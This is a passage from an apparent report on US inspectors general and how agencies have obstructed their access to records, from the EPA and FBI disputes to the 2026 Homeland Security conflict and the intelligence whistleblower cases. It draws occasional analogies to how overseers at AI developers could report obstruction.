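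Wheeler's lawyers revived the 1977 argument. The EPA Office of General Counsel's *Response to Acting EPA Inspector General's November 7, 2019 Reply* (2019) cites the old Justice Department opinion and concludes that the administrator ultimately controls the information an IG asks for. It adds that an IG can demand documents but cannot compel an employee to sit for an interview, and that testimony to Congress is not a proper subject for an IG to investigate. The lawyers had a good case on interviews, because the Supreme Court had observed in 1999 that IGs can subpoena documents but not witnesses. Their broader claim was weaker, because it would let an IG investigate only what the administrator was willing to reveal. Legal Planet's *EPA v. the Inspector General* (2019) also doubts that the Constitution stops Congress from requiring officials to report to it without their superiors' permission,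 since Congress places many other duties on particular officials.

The letter got Sheehan part of what he wanted. In December the House Oversight Committee (2019) and other committees told Wheeler that they had first learned of the problem from the letter. Jackson gave the investigators their interview on 18 December, seven weeks after Sheehan signed the letter. "I just wanted it to be over with," Jackson told Bogardus (2020), in *Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down*. But he never named his source for the testimony to the auditors. They had to publish their report without an answer, and the EPA stood by its lawyers' opinion.

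The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* found that Jackson and a colleague, Charles Munoz, had arranged for the agency to keep paying two people after dismissing them. It also found that Munoz had received an improper pay rise and had claimed pay for hours when he was absent. The Associated Press' *2 Trump EPA appointees defrauded agency of $130K, watchdog finds* reported a total loss of more than $130,000. Jackson had already admitted to some of this in July, so the second interview was useful but not the main basis for the case.

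The seven-day letter mentioned none of this. It gave the dates of the requests and quoted the refusals. From this the committees could see that a senior official was obstructing the IG, and they did not need to know what the investigators suspected. Similarly, an overseer at an AI developer could report that a manager had refused for six weeks to hand over a set of access logs, without sending anyone the logs or explaining how the company protects its models.

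### How the Act handles secrets

Most serious problems are hard to describe without revealing sensitive information, so the Act sets different rules for reporting to the public and to Congress. It does not authorise an IG to publish information that another law prohibits disclosing, that an executive order protects for reasons of national security or foreign affairs, or that belongs to an open criminal investigation. Under the U.S. Code, however, nothing in the Act permits anyone to withhold information from Congress or its committees, except for tax records, which have their own procedure.

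An IG's office may not reveal a whistleblower's identity to Congress or the public in these reports unless the whistleblower consents.

The clause on Congress prevents an agency from using the Act as an excuse for secrecy, but it does not oblige an IG to hand over everything a committee requests. In a 1989 opinion, the Department of Justice concluded that the Act's reporting duties do not require IGs to give Congress confidential information about open criminal investigations. When a committee requests such information under its general oversight power, the executive branch and Congress have to weigh their competing interests. So although the seven-day rule became law, the 1977 concern about spoiling prosecutions still limits what IGs must tell Congress.

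### When a department head may stop an inquiry

The Departments of Defense and Justice wanted to limit what inspectors general could investigate, as well as what they could disclose. In 1981, when Congress was considering whether to give the two departments inspectors general, Defense insisted that its secretary be able to keep the IG out of any matter. Justice wanted its IG to have no authority over law enforcement, litigation or prisons, which the House Committee on Government Operations thought would exclude almost everything the department did.

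Congress eventually gave both departments an IG with wide jurisdiction and gave their heads a limited power to stop an inquiry. According to Kaiser and Duffy, the heads of Defense, Justice and the Treasury may prohibit an audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to certain kinds of information:

- ongoing criminal investigations
- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence and counterintelligence matters
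- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The secretary of homeland security later received a similar power. An agency head who uses this power must give the IG reasons, and the IG passes them on to particular committees of Congress. The committees then know that the head stopped an inquiry and why, and they can question the head about it, in private if necessary.

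This arrangement is better than an unwritten veto because the head must choose a ground from a list that does not include avoiding embarrassment. Still, the head decides whether the ground applies, and a phrase like "sensitive operational plans" could cover a great deal in a defence department. The notice to Congress is the only check in the procedure, and it works only if a committee follows it up. A frontier developer might reasonably want a similar power, for instance to keep most of its auditors away from a model's weights, but unless it had to notify someone outside the company, nobody else would review its reasons.

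### Splitting a report into open and closed parts

When an inquiry goes ahead, the IG can often write one version for the public and a fuller one for Congress. A 2008 law sets out how to do this for contract audits. IGs add an annex to their semiannual report that lists completed contract audits with significant findings, such as more than $10 million in costs that the auditors questioned. The public version may leave out anything exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, including trade secrets. The IG, rather than the contractor, makes these cuts and must mark each one. The IG must also send the complete annex to specified congressional committees within seven days of issuing the semiannual report.

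IGs can divide a classified subject in much the same way. In 2008 Congress ordered a review of the surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had secretly authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress required an unclassified report and allowed a classified annex. Five inspectors general, including those of the Justice Department and the National Security Agency, published the open report in July 2009 and gave Congress a much longer classified account. The open report described how few officials had known about the programme and how the government's lawyers came to disagree over its legality. It referred to the parts still secret only as "Other Intelligence Activities". The public could therefore judge how officials had made their decisions, while the details of what the agency had collected stayed classified. The government released redacted versions of the classified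 volumes in 2015, after The New York Times sued for them.

The division worked because the most important criticisms were about who had approved what and on whose advice. It would work less well if the main finding were technical, such as one about a model's answers to questions on pathogens.

### Does dual reporting work?

In fiscal year 2024, 73 IG offices with more than 14,000 staff reported about $71.1 billion in "monetary accomplishments", according to the official summary cited in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026). That is around $5 million per employee. But such totals can include savings that an IG has identified and nobody has yet made. The Act distinguishes between costs that an IG has questioned, costs that managers agree to disallow, and money that the agency recovers.

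Even accurate savings figures would not show that reporting to Congress produced the savings. In 1977, before most agencies had an inspector general, their auditors were already bringing in more than they cost. NASA estimated that its auditors recovered three to four times what it spent on them, and the General Services Administration put its ratio of savings to costs at 20 to 1. Those auditors reported only within their agencies. The figures are good evidence that auditing pays for itself, but a fair test of dual reporting would have to compare similar offices that do and do not report to Congress. In 1998, twenty years after the Act, Kaiser and Duffy still listed the measurement of IGs' effectiveness as an open issue. They suggested studying, among other questions, whether agencies had carried out the corrections IGs proposed, and with what results.

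The better evidence for dual reporting comes from particular disputes. At the EPA, Sheehan's staff had spent weeks asking Jackson and his superiors for cooperation. The offer of a second interview came on the day the letter was due in Congress. That timing suggests the prospect of congressional attention persuaded the agency when private requests had not. But this is one case, and the agency agreed to only one of the two requests.

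Seven-day letters are also unusual. Bogardus called the EPA letter "rare", and OK Energy Today's *Former Inhofe aide squares off with EPA's Inspector General* (2019) described sending it as "virtually unprecedented". Deterrence may explain why. An agency head who knows that the IG can send such a letter has good reason to settle first, so the power could be effective even though IGs rarely use it. The same article mentions an earlier EPA audit that fits this explanation. Career officials warned that Jackson and other political appointees were "close to impeding the audit", and the two sides eventually settled the matter.

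The other explanation is that IGs are reluctant to send the letter. An IG needs the agency's cooperation every day and may lose much of its goodwill by accusing its leaders of a flagrant abuse. The president can also dismiss the IG. Under the Obama administration, officials and the EPA's IG fought for years over documents from a small homeland security office. A quick and credible threat to send a letter should have ended that dispute much sooner. The threat alone also failed in 2019, when the agency ignored the draft letter and acted only once the final one was on its way to Congress.

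Both explanations are probably true of some agencies. Part of the pattern may also be that IGs have less need of a formal letter when they can telephone a committee's staff or publish an audit. It would help to know how often IGs show an agency head a draft letter and then never send it. If that happens often and the problem goes away, deterrence is the better explanation. Reluctance is more likely if semiannual reports keep describing obstruction that never led to a letter.

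Critics also complain that IGs focus too much on results they can count. Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's inspector general, write that people have mostly judged IGs by arrests, indictments and money saved or recovered, so the offices have concentrated on what goes wrong in government. The law has encouraged this by requiring tables of questioned costs, criminal referrals and indictments in the semiannual reports. They think IGs should care more about whether government improves, and should report when a programme works. Their example is a 2023 Chicago audit, which found that the city's programme for moving people out of homeless encampments largely succeeded in housing its participants and keeping them housed. The audit recovered no money and led to no arrests, but it corrected a public belief that the city was clearing encampments improperly.

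Counting findings would distort safety work even more, because the best result of safety work is often that an accident doesn't happen. If an AI developer judged its overseers by the number of problems they found, they could do well by reporting dozens of incomplete access records. A correct warning that a model was too dangerous to release would count as one finding, and if the company acted on it, nothing would happen to prove the overseer right.

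## Disputes over what inspectors general may see

The 1978 Act gave each IG access to "all records" about their agency's programmes. This caused little trouble at the Department of Justice until 2010, when lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, decided that some records were exempt.

### The FBI's review of files before release

The FBI had routinely given the department's IG whatever the office asked for. In 2010 its lawyers concluded that other laws restricted three kinds of material:

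- grand jury material, meaning the testimony and documents that prosecutors put before the citizens who decide whether to bring charges
- recordings and transcripts from court-approved wiretaps
- credit information that the FBI obtains from credit agencies in counterintelligence cases

In practice, this affected much more than these three. A case file might have a few lines of grand jury testimony among thousands of ordinary pages, and the FBI's lawyers had to read the whole file to find them before the IG could see any of it.

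The dispute held up a review of how the department detained material witnesses, people held because they may have evidence about a crime. It also affected the review of Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns in the hope of tracing them to Mexican drug cartels. In both cases the attorney general or the deputy attorney general eventually gave the IG permission to see the documents. Michael Horowitz, who became IG in 2012, objected to needing permission at all. The next attorney general could refuse it, and an IG who expected to need it again would have a reason to avoid offending the officials who grant it.

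Other agencies were making similar claims. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general wrote to Congress about the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. The Peace Corps had withheld details of sexual assaults on its volunteers, citing a law that protected the victims' confidentiality. The Chemical Safety Board had withheld documents on the grounds that they were privileged legal advice. The inspectors general feared that other agencies would copy these arguments.

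Congress first tried to settle the matter through the budget. In December 2014 it barred the Justice Department from spending money to deny its IG timely access to records, unless the 1978 Act expressly limited that access. It also told the IG to report any failure to comply within five days. Horowitz used the rule the following February, in two cases where FBI employees said the bureau had punished them for whistleblowing. He had asked for records on 26 September and 29 October 2014. On 3 February 2015 the FBI's lawyers were still reviewing them, so the accused party was deciding when investigators would see the evidence.

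### The legal arguments and the 2015 opinion

Horowitz relied on the wording of the 1978 Act. The clause on getting information from an IG's own agency has no exception for secrecy laws, while a neighbouring clause on other agencies allows for legal restrictions. Congress evidently chose to leave such a limit out of the first clause. The Act also lets the attorney general stop certain sensitive inquiries, but only with notice to Congress. That procedure would have little purpose if the department's lawyers could withhold the same material without telling anyone.

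The FBI's lawyers relied on the secrecy laws, each of which lists who may receive the information and does not include inspectors general. Courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one, and they hesitate to conclude that Congress meant to override a long-standing protection with a single broad word. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's own civil lawyers had no automatic access to grand jury material. The secrecy also protects outsiders, such as witnesses and people whose calls the FBI has overheard. An FBI employee could face punishment for unlawful disclosure, so some caution was reasonable.

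The deputy attorney general asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, to resolve the question. In July 2015 the office mostly agreed with the FBI. It concluded that the department could give the IG the restricted material for many inquiries but not all, because each inquiry had to serve a purpose allowed by the relevant secrecy law, such as enforcing criminal law. It also found that neither the general promise of "all records" nor the budget rule overrode those laws.

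The opinion was a defensible interpretation of the secrecy laws, but it made for poor oversight because officials in the department under review would decide, for each inquiry, whether the IG's purpose qualified. Lawyers at the Commerce Department soon cited it when they withheld confidential business information about trade cases from their own IG.

### What the Inspector General Empowerment Act changed

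Congress overruled the opinion in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. An IG is now entitled to "timely" access to all of the agency's records. Another law can restrict that access only if it expressly mentions the inspector general and limits what the IG may see, so a general secrecy law is no longer enough. The Justice Department's IG can get grand jury material on the same terms. Other IGs must request it from the attorney general, who can refuse on listed grounds such as harm to a prosecution. The Act also exempted IGs from a privacy law that had slowed their comparisons of records across databases.

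The change appears to have worked at the Justice Department. Horowitz's office examined more than a million documents, many of them highly classified, for a 2019 report on the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. An inquiry on that scale would have been very hard if FBI lawyers had first searched every file for material to withhold.

The Act doesn't specify how many days "timely" allows, or whether access means a login to a database or copies of what the agency selects from it. It left some department heads with the power to stop an inquiry. It also gave IGs no way to force their own agencies to comply. An IG can subpoena a contractor's documents but not a federal agency's.

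### The Homeland Security dispute of 2026

On 2 March 2026, Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told six congressional leaders in a letter that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, later released the letter. It lists 11 denials of access, nine of which concern eight databases. Most of the databases belong to three of the department's agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

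| Database | What it covers | What happened, by the IG's account |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Integrated Database | ICE's enforcement work | ICE ended about ten years of access on 19 November 2025, at CBP's request |
| Integrated Security Management System | Staff and contractors eligible to see secrets | The department revoked investigators' standing access on 29 September 2025 |
| Counterintelligence Information Management System | Counterintelligence investigations | The department's intelligence office blocked a criminal investigation and an audit |
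| BorderStat | Border crossings and inspections | CBP refused direct access |
| TECS | Border screening and admission | CBP refused access |
| Secure Flight | Airline passenger screening | TSA supplied extracts but no direct access |
| Unified Immigration Portal | Arrests, detentions and releases | CBP offered only predefined extracts |
| Integrated Decision Support | ICE data needed for an audit | ICE refused access |

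The other two denials concern secret programmes run by intelligence agencies outside the department. Those agencies had approved access for Cuffari or his staff, but the department's intelligence office would not give the security briefing required first. Cuffari calls the briefing "purely ministerial", meaning that the office has no discretion over it. The refusal stalled his review of how the Secret Service handled intelligence about threats, opened after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump in July 2024.

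Cuffari considered one criminal investigation the worst example. Another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join it, and on 3 April 2025 his investigators requested access to the counterintelligence database. In July the department promised access if the director of national intelligence authorised it. The investigators had that authorisation by 5 September but still had no access six months later. The department wanted them first to explain the investigation to officials who, Cuffari wrote, might be connected to the people under suspicion.

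Cuffari asked the secretary, Kristi Noem, for help on 19 December. Six weeks later, the department's general counsel, James Percival, replied. He required more justification for each request, under a test with "six distinct variables" that Cuffari could not find in the law. He also accused Cuffari of wanting "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to the department's systems, which Cuffari denied. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Announces Investigation of Potential Obstruction of DHS Inspector General's Oversight*, Percival added that reporting the dispute to Congress would be in "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation". But Percival's office also asked Cuffari to enclose the reply with any such report, and he did so.

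Two days after the letter, Noem told a House committee that Cuffari could see anything once he provided a "scoping memo" setting out what he was looking into, according to QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026). The department said it needed a memo for classified databases because people may see secrets only if their work requires it, and because other agencies own much of the information.

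That argument is partly persuasive for the classified systems, but it does not explain why the intelligence office blocked access that the agencies owning two of the programmes had already approved. It also does not explain the refusals over immigration data, some of which Cuffari's staff had used for years. His office already gives written notice of the subject and scope of every audit, but a memo about a criminal investigation could warn the suspects. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, told The Hill that in five years he had never given his department such a memo for an investigation.

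Percival's letter also raised the possibility of "fishing expeditions", an objection that fits a few of the requests better than the rest. Cuffari wanted the immigration portal for general risk assessments that would help him choose future subjects, not for a particular inquiry. But an IG who may look at data only after naming a suspected problem will miss the problems nobody suspects. The law supports Cuffari, since it covers all records about the department's programmes. It allows refusal only if an act of Congress expressly limits the IG's access or the secretary uses a formal power to restrict an inquiry. Cuffari said that Percival cited no such act and that no secretary had ever sent him the written notice that the formal power requires. But according to Duckworth, a Democratic senator, Percival had reminded Cuffari's staff that the power existed. Noem had also asked for a list of all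 open inquiries so that she could consider using it.

Cuffari is an imperfect witness. In 2024 a panel of inspectors general and other investigative officials found that he had abused his authority, mostly through an outside investigation of former employees who had questioned his qualifications. The panel recommended discipline up to removal, but President Biden took no action, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026). The findings give the department some reason to distrust him personally, but the right of access belongs to the office, and the department can easily check his dated list of requests.

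The disagreement also predates Noem. Cuffari asked for BorderStat ten days before Trump returned to office. In 2022 Republican lawmakers said that the department had told employees in a memo how to avoid handing over documents or giving access to systems (House Oversight Committee, *Comer, Oversight Republicans Probe Department of Homeland Security*, 2022). The Washington Times (2024) reported a complaint that the department had delayed records about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol and had suggested, without giving a legal reason, that the IG might have no right to some of them.

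Trump removed Noem later in March 2026, mainly over her handling of contracts. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, promised at his confirmation hearing to do "everything required of me by law" (Alvarez, Cohen and Williams, *DHS internal watchdog launches investigation into handling of contracts under Noem, Lewandowski*). CBP has continued to cooperate with the IG on a separate audit, sending evidence in April and July that it had fixed faults in its access controls, according to FedScoop. But by early December 2026 the department had not announced that it had restored any of the eight databases.

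A lapse in the department's funding made it harder to settle the matter. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) records that in April the IG's office had paused about 85% of its audits and reviews. On 4 November House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter in which Bennie Thompson, their senior member, accused the department of also repeatedly refusing the committee's requests for information. He gave it until 2 December to answer them all.

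### How an agency can obstruct without refusing

An inspector general who is refused access outright has something definite to report. Most of what happened at the FBI and Homeland Security was less definite, and officials could describe each step as ordinary caution.

Legal review before release is the easiest limit on access to defend, since some files contain protected material. It becomes obstruction when it has no deadline, or when the lawyers work for the people under investigation. An agency could let the IG's staff read the files immediately under the same duty of secrecy, and have the agency's lawyers mark what must stay out of any published report. This would keep nearly all the protection, because the harm that secrecy laws guard against comes mostly from wider disclosure.

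Delaying access can do as much damage as refusing it, because evidence doesn't always last. In 2024, after Hurricane Milton, workers for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, skipped 11 Florida homes that displayed signs supporting Trump. Cuffari's auditors wanted to know whether this had happened in other disasters, and in March 2025 they asked for FEMA's records of its visits to survivors. FEMA was slow to provide them, and in September the contractor shut down the system that held them because Noem had not acted on a request to renew its funding. Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026) reports that the auditors could not answer their question. FEMA said it would need a new contract to get the data back. An AI developer that automatically deletes its logs after 90 days could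 cause a similar loss, without anyone intending it, by taking four months to answer its overseer.

Delay also postpones the point at which an IG can say that the agency has refused. By law, an IG is to go to the department head when officials "unreasonably" refuse a request, and an official who keeps promising an answer has not obviously refused. Even an IG who does report may describe the problem too vaguely. In 2021 Cuffari told Congress that parts of his department had "significantly delayed" his access to records about the attack on the Capitol. SC Magazine points out that his report mentioned neither the Secret Service nor its erased text messages. According to The Intercept (2022), Cuffari reportedly knew of the deletions as early as May 2021 but did not notify the House committee investigating the attack until July 2022. His 2026 letter named each system and dated each request, which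 made it far harder to overlook.

An agency can also give auditors copies of data prepared by its own staff instead of direct access to the database. At TSA, Cuffari's auditors received extracts from the passenger database but could not check them. Agency staff choose which rows an extract includes, so an auditor who cannot search the original cannot tell what is missing. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a list of failed safety tests compiled by the team that ran them.

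Asking for records case by case also reveals what investigators are looking into. When Cuffari's staff had standing access to the department's security files, they could look up an employee without telling anyone. Now they have to name the employee to officials who may know that person.

Even a direct login may not keep a search private, because the system usually logs who looked at what, and whoever runs it can normally read the log. Senate staff investigating the CIA's interrogation programme, for example, worked on computers that the agency had set up for them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, although a later CIA panel recommended no discipline. The agency had a legitimate interest in knowing whether anyone had misused its secrets. Giving the log to a security officer outside the agency would serve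 that interest without showing the agency what its overseers were reading. Auditors at AI developers would face the same problem in the monitored workrooms that Gomez and colleagues propose.

### Which remedies worked

Permission from the attorney general solved the problem one inquiry at a time. The 2014 budget rule produced dated reports to Congress but did not change the department's legal position. The 2016 Act changed that position and is the clearest success. It worked in a case where the obstacle was a legal argument, and the officials making that argument would follow the law once Congress clarified it.

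The law was already clear at Homeland Security. Cuffari reported directly to the committees, without the week's delay that a seven-day letter involves, and his report quickly drew attention from both parties. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, read from it at a hearing with Noem and threatened to hold up Senate business until the department answered his questions. Peters had his staff open an investigation, though a committee's minority generally cannot issue subpoenas by itself. The pressure made Noem explain the refusals in public, but it has not visibly restored the IG's access to any database. Congress could also make part of the department's budget depend on access, or set a deadline after which the IG could ask a court to order access.

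Reporting an access problem also carries a personal risk. On 23 May 2025 René Rocque, the acting inspector general of the Department of Education, told House committees that the department had spent six weeks delaying or denying her requests for documents, staff and information. Trump removed her from the post on 4 June (Pasternak 2026, *Undoing Accountability*).

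## How classified complaints reach Congress

Cuffari could list the databases he had lost access to without revealing what was in them. An intelligence officer often cannot report wrongdoing without revealing secrets, because the wrongdoing itself may be classified, and describing it to the wrong person can be a crime.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence staff a lawful way to take classified complaints to Congress. Congress wanted staff to be able to report to it "while safeguarding the classified information involved". In 2010 it also created an inspector general (IG) for the whole intelligence community, with a nearly identical procedure. The IG works in the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies and answers to the president. The IG's office has since handled a complaint about President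 Trump in 2019 and one about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, in 2025.

### The procedure and its deadlines

Employees of intelligence agencies, people on loan to them and contractors' employees can all use the procedure. The complaint has to raise an urgent concern, which means one of three things:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of the law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity
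- a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or the deliberate withholding of an important fact
- a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern

Disagreements about policy do not count. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* sets out what happens next:

1. The employee gives the complaint to the IG.
2. The IG has 14 days to decide whether it "appears credible", and then sends the decision and the complaint to the DNI.
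3. The DNI has seven days to forward both to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the IG does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first send the DNI, through the IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact them. The employee must then obtain and follow the DNI's instructions on how to do so securely.

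The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days of taking it. Courts cannot review anything the inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence does under the procedure.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within three weeks, the last of which works much like a seven-day letter.

The direct route is weaker because the law sets no deadline for the Director of National Intelligence to give an employee the required instructions for contacting Congress securely. The director can block this route by doing nothing, and an employee who goes ahead without instructions breaks the procedure's rules. Requiring instructions is reasonable because an employee may not know which committee staff hold the right clearance or where they can safely discuss a secret programme.

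In 2014, Congress allowed anyone who has complained to the inspector general to tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that the complaint exists and when it was submitted. They don't need permission, and the committee can then ask the Director of National Intelligence where the complaint is.

### The 2019 complaint about the call to Ukraine

On 12 August 2019 the office of Michael Atkinson, then the Intelligence Community Inspector General, received a complaint about a 25 July telephone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). It alleged that Trump had pressed Zelenskyy to take actions that would help Trump win re-election in 2020. The complainant submitted a letter addressed to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees, with a separate classified appendix, much as inspectors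 general attach classified annexes to their own reports.

Atkinson's staff spent the 14 days on a preliminary review. They confirmed that the complainant worked in the intelligence community, had authorised access to the information and knew the subject. The complainant had not heard the call, but other information the staff gathered supported the allegation. They also found some signs that the complainant favoured a rival candidate, but these did not change Atkinson's view. He did not request the White House's record of the call during the review because he expected negotiations over it to outlast his deadline. On 26 August he found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI. At the same time he asked the White House to preserve its records of the call and give him access to them.

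McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three senior House Republicans, later objected that the complaint was second-hand and relied on press reports and speculation. Gabbard's Office of the Director of National Intelligence made the same criticism in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), published with transcripts of Atkinson's closed-door testimony. Second-hand evidence is a reason for caution, but an inspector general with two weeks has to decide only whether a complaint appears credible. Proving it would take a full investigation, and Atkinson told Maguire that the call records would be relevant to one.

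Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, calculated that Maguire had to forward the complaint by 2 September (Schiff 2019). Maguire consulted the Department of Justice instead. On 3 September, the department's Office of Legal Counsel advised him that he did not have to forward it. The same office had sided with the FBI in 2015 over IGs' access to records.

### The executive's argument and the inspector general's reply

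The published version of the advice, the Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), relies mainly on the definition of an urgent concern. At the time, an urgent concern had to involve an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI. The president is not part of the intelligence community, and the lawyers argued that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity. They concluded that the complaint did not raise an urgent concern, so none of the later steps applied, including the seven-day deadline. They wrote that the IG's job was "to watch the watchers", not to investigate foreign threats. The Justice Department sent the complaint to its Criminal Division.

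In a letter to the committees on 13 September, Maguire's general counsel, Jason Klitenic, argued that reading the law to let employees send classified complaints to Congress on their own authority would raise serious constitutional questions (ODNI, 2019). He cited President Clinton's signing statement for the 1998 Act, which claimed a right to control the disclosure of certain classified information, and a similar warning from the Obama administration in 2010. The argument resembles the Justice Department's 1977 objection to inspectors general. Klitenic also wrote that the complaint involved potentially privileged communications by people outside the intelligence community, which Maguire could not release on his own authority.

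Atkinson's main answer, which he had already given in August, was that the DNI leads the intelligence agencies' work against foreign interference in elections, and that a 2018 order signed by Trump required the DNI to assess such interference after each election. He added that a president who sought foreign help in an election would expose himself to pressure from any foreign intelligence service that knew about it. He also noted that, according to the complaint, Trump had suspended security aid to Ukraine. If Trump's motive was improper, the suspension might affect the intelligence budget, which the DNI manages.

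Past practice also supported Atkinson. The DNI had told the IG to send earlier complaints to the committees even when they did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. Klitenic answered that those complaints had concerned the intelligence community itself.

The lawyers had the better argument about the definition. The DNI's duty to guard against foreign interference does not make a president's telephone call an activity the DNI runs. Their argument about who should decide was weaker. In October a council representing the inspectors general argued that the law left the decision on urgency to the IG. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the law gave neither the IG nor the DNI the final say, and that every official had to check whether the statute applied before acting on it. But Maguire, as DNI, held the complaint and no court could review his decision, so his reading prevailed. He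 and the Justice Department's lawyers all worked for the president, whom the complaint accused.

The council also pointed to a separate allegation, that White House lawyers had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for highly secret intelligence, which could count as misuse of an intelligence system. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that Atkinson had not relied on this allegation in August, and that Maguire had since testified that the matter was outside his authority. Atkinson had based his finding on the most serious allegation, so the executive could reject the finding without answering the allegation closest to the wording of the statute.

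### Telling Congress that a complaint exists

On 9 September, a week after the deadline, Intelligence Community Inspector General Atkinson wrote to Schiff and to Devin Nunes, the senior Republican on the House committee. Atkinson gave the date of the complaint and said that he had found it urgent and credible, and that Maguire had not forwarded it and believed he did not have to. The letter did not mention Trump, Ukraine or a telephone call.

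Atkinson wrote again on 17 September. By then he had asked Maguire for permission to disclose "at the very least, the general subject matter" of the complaint, and had not received it. He disagreed with Maguire's decision but considered himself bound by it and complied. He suggested that there might be "a gap in the law". The complainant had followed the procedure in good faith and now had no instructions for contacting the committees. Maguire had personally promised to protect the complainant from reprisals, but Atkinson pointed out that nobody could enforce that promise in court.

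Although Atkinson could not send the complaint itself, he could report the dispute over it in this second letter because the law requires the IG to tell the committees immediately about any unresolved disagreement with the DNI that affects the IG's duties.

Schiff responded to Atkinson's first letter by writing to Maguire the next day and issuing a subpoena on 13 September. On 24 September the complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, gave notice that his client intended to contact the committee directly and asked Maguire for instructions. Schiff acknowledged this the same day. McCarthy and colleagues date the public release of the redacted complaint to 25 September, 16 days after Atkinson's first letter. The Office of Legal Counsel, which had advised against forwarding the complaint, later wrote that Atkinson's notice began a process that "led directly" to Trump's decision to release it, along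 with Atkinson's findings and the record of the call. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

ODNI told Schiff that Maguire "took no steps to prevent" Atkinson from revealing that the complaint existed. This was sensible, because the existence of a complaint is rarely secret, and hiding it would have made Maguire look as if he were protecting the president.

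Still, the White House faced other pressure besides the notice. Newspapers had begun to report what the complaint was about, and Schiff, unlike Peters in 2026, could issue subpoenas because his party controlled the House.

An overseer at an AI developer could send the same kind of notice to a regulator. It might say that on 3 March the overseer reported a problem it considered serious, and that company policy required managers to pass the report on within seven days, but that they had not. This would reveal nothing about the model, but it could expose the person who first raised the problem. If only five engineers knew about it, a manager might work out from the date which of them spoke up.

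### What Congress changed before the next complaint

In March 2022 Congress gave the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* lists who makes that determination among several questions about the law that Congress has since tried to clarify. In December 2022 Congress also widened the definition of an urgent concern. The problem no longer has to fall under the DNI's authority or involve classified information, as long as it concerns a federal intelligence activity and is a matter of national security. The Justice Department could still argue that a president's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, but the IG would now decide.

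Under amendments made in December 2024, a parallel section of the U.S. Code, which covers IGs across the intelligence agencies, also protects the route for former employees and contractors whose complaints concern their time in the job. The amendments also require complaints to be in writing, and the IG must help an employee write one or make a record of a spoken complaint. The IG's 14 days now begin when the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress. Previously, an employee who only wanted advice could start the 14 days by accident.

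Under the same section, if a complaint would create a conflict of interest for the head of an agency, the head must return it to the IG, who sends it to the DNI instead. This could work well for a complaint about the director of the National Security Agency if the director admits to the conflict, but it doesn't help when the complaint is about the DNI.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

According to Whistleblower Aid (2026), the legal organisation representing the complainant, the case began in mid-April 2025, when its client gave the IG's office a one-page complaint. The client did not know who would be able to read it and deliberately left out the most tightly restricted information. On 9 May Gabbard placed one of her top advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the IG's office, where he continued to report to her, according to a Washington Post article that the lawyers quote. His appointment gave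 the client more reason to worry about who might read the complaint, even if he never saw it.

The IG and members of Congress date the complaint to May. The complainant alleged that Gabbard had restricted the distribution of an intelligence report for political purposes and that her office's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. Tamara Johnson, the acting IG, treated the complaint as urgent. Newsday (2026) reported that in June she found the allegation about distribution did not appear credible and was "unable to assess" the one about the lawyers. On 6 June the complainant asked Gabbard's office for instructions on contacting the committees, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026).

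It is debatable whether Gabbard then had seven days to forward the complaint. The law requires the IG to decide whether a complaint appears credible and, "upon making such a determination", to send it to the DNI. In 2019 Atkinson read this as requiring the IG to send the complaint either way, so the DNI would have to forward even one the IG did not find credible. The Office of Legal Counsel described the duty as applying only if the complaint appears credible. On that reading, Johnson's findings left the complainant with only the direct route, which depended on instructions from Gabbard and had no deadline.

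#### What held it up

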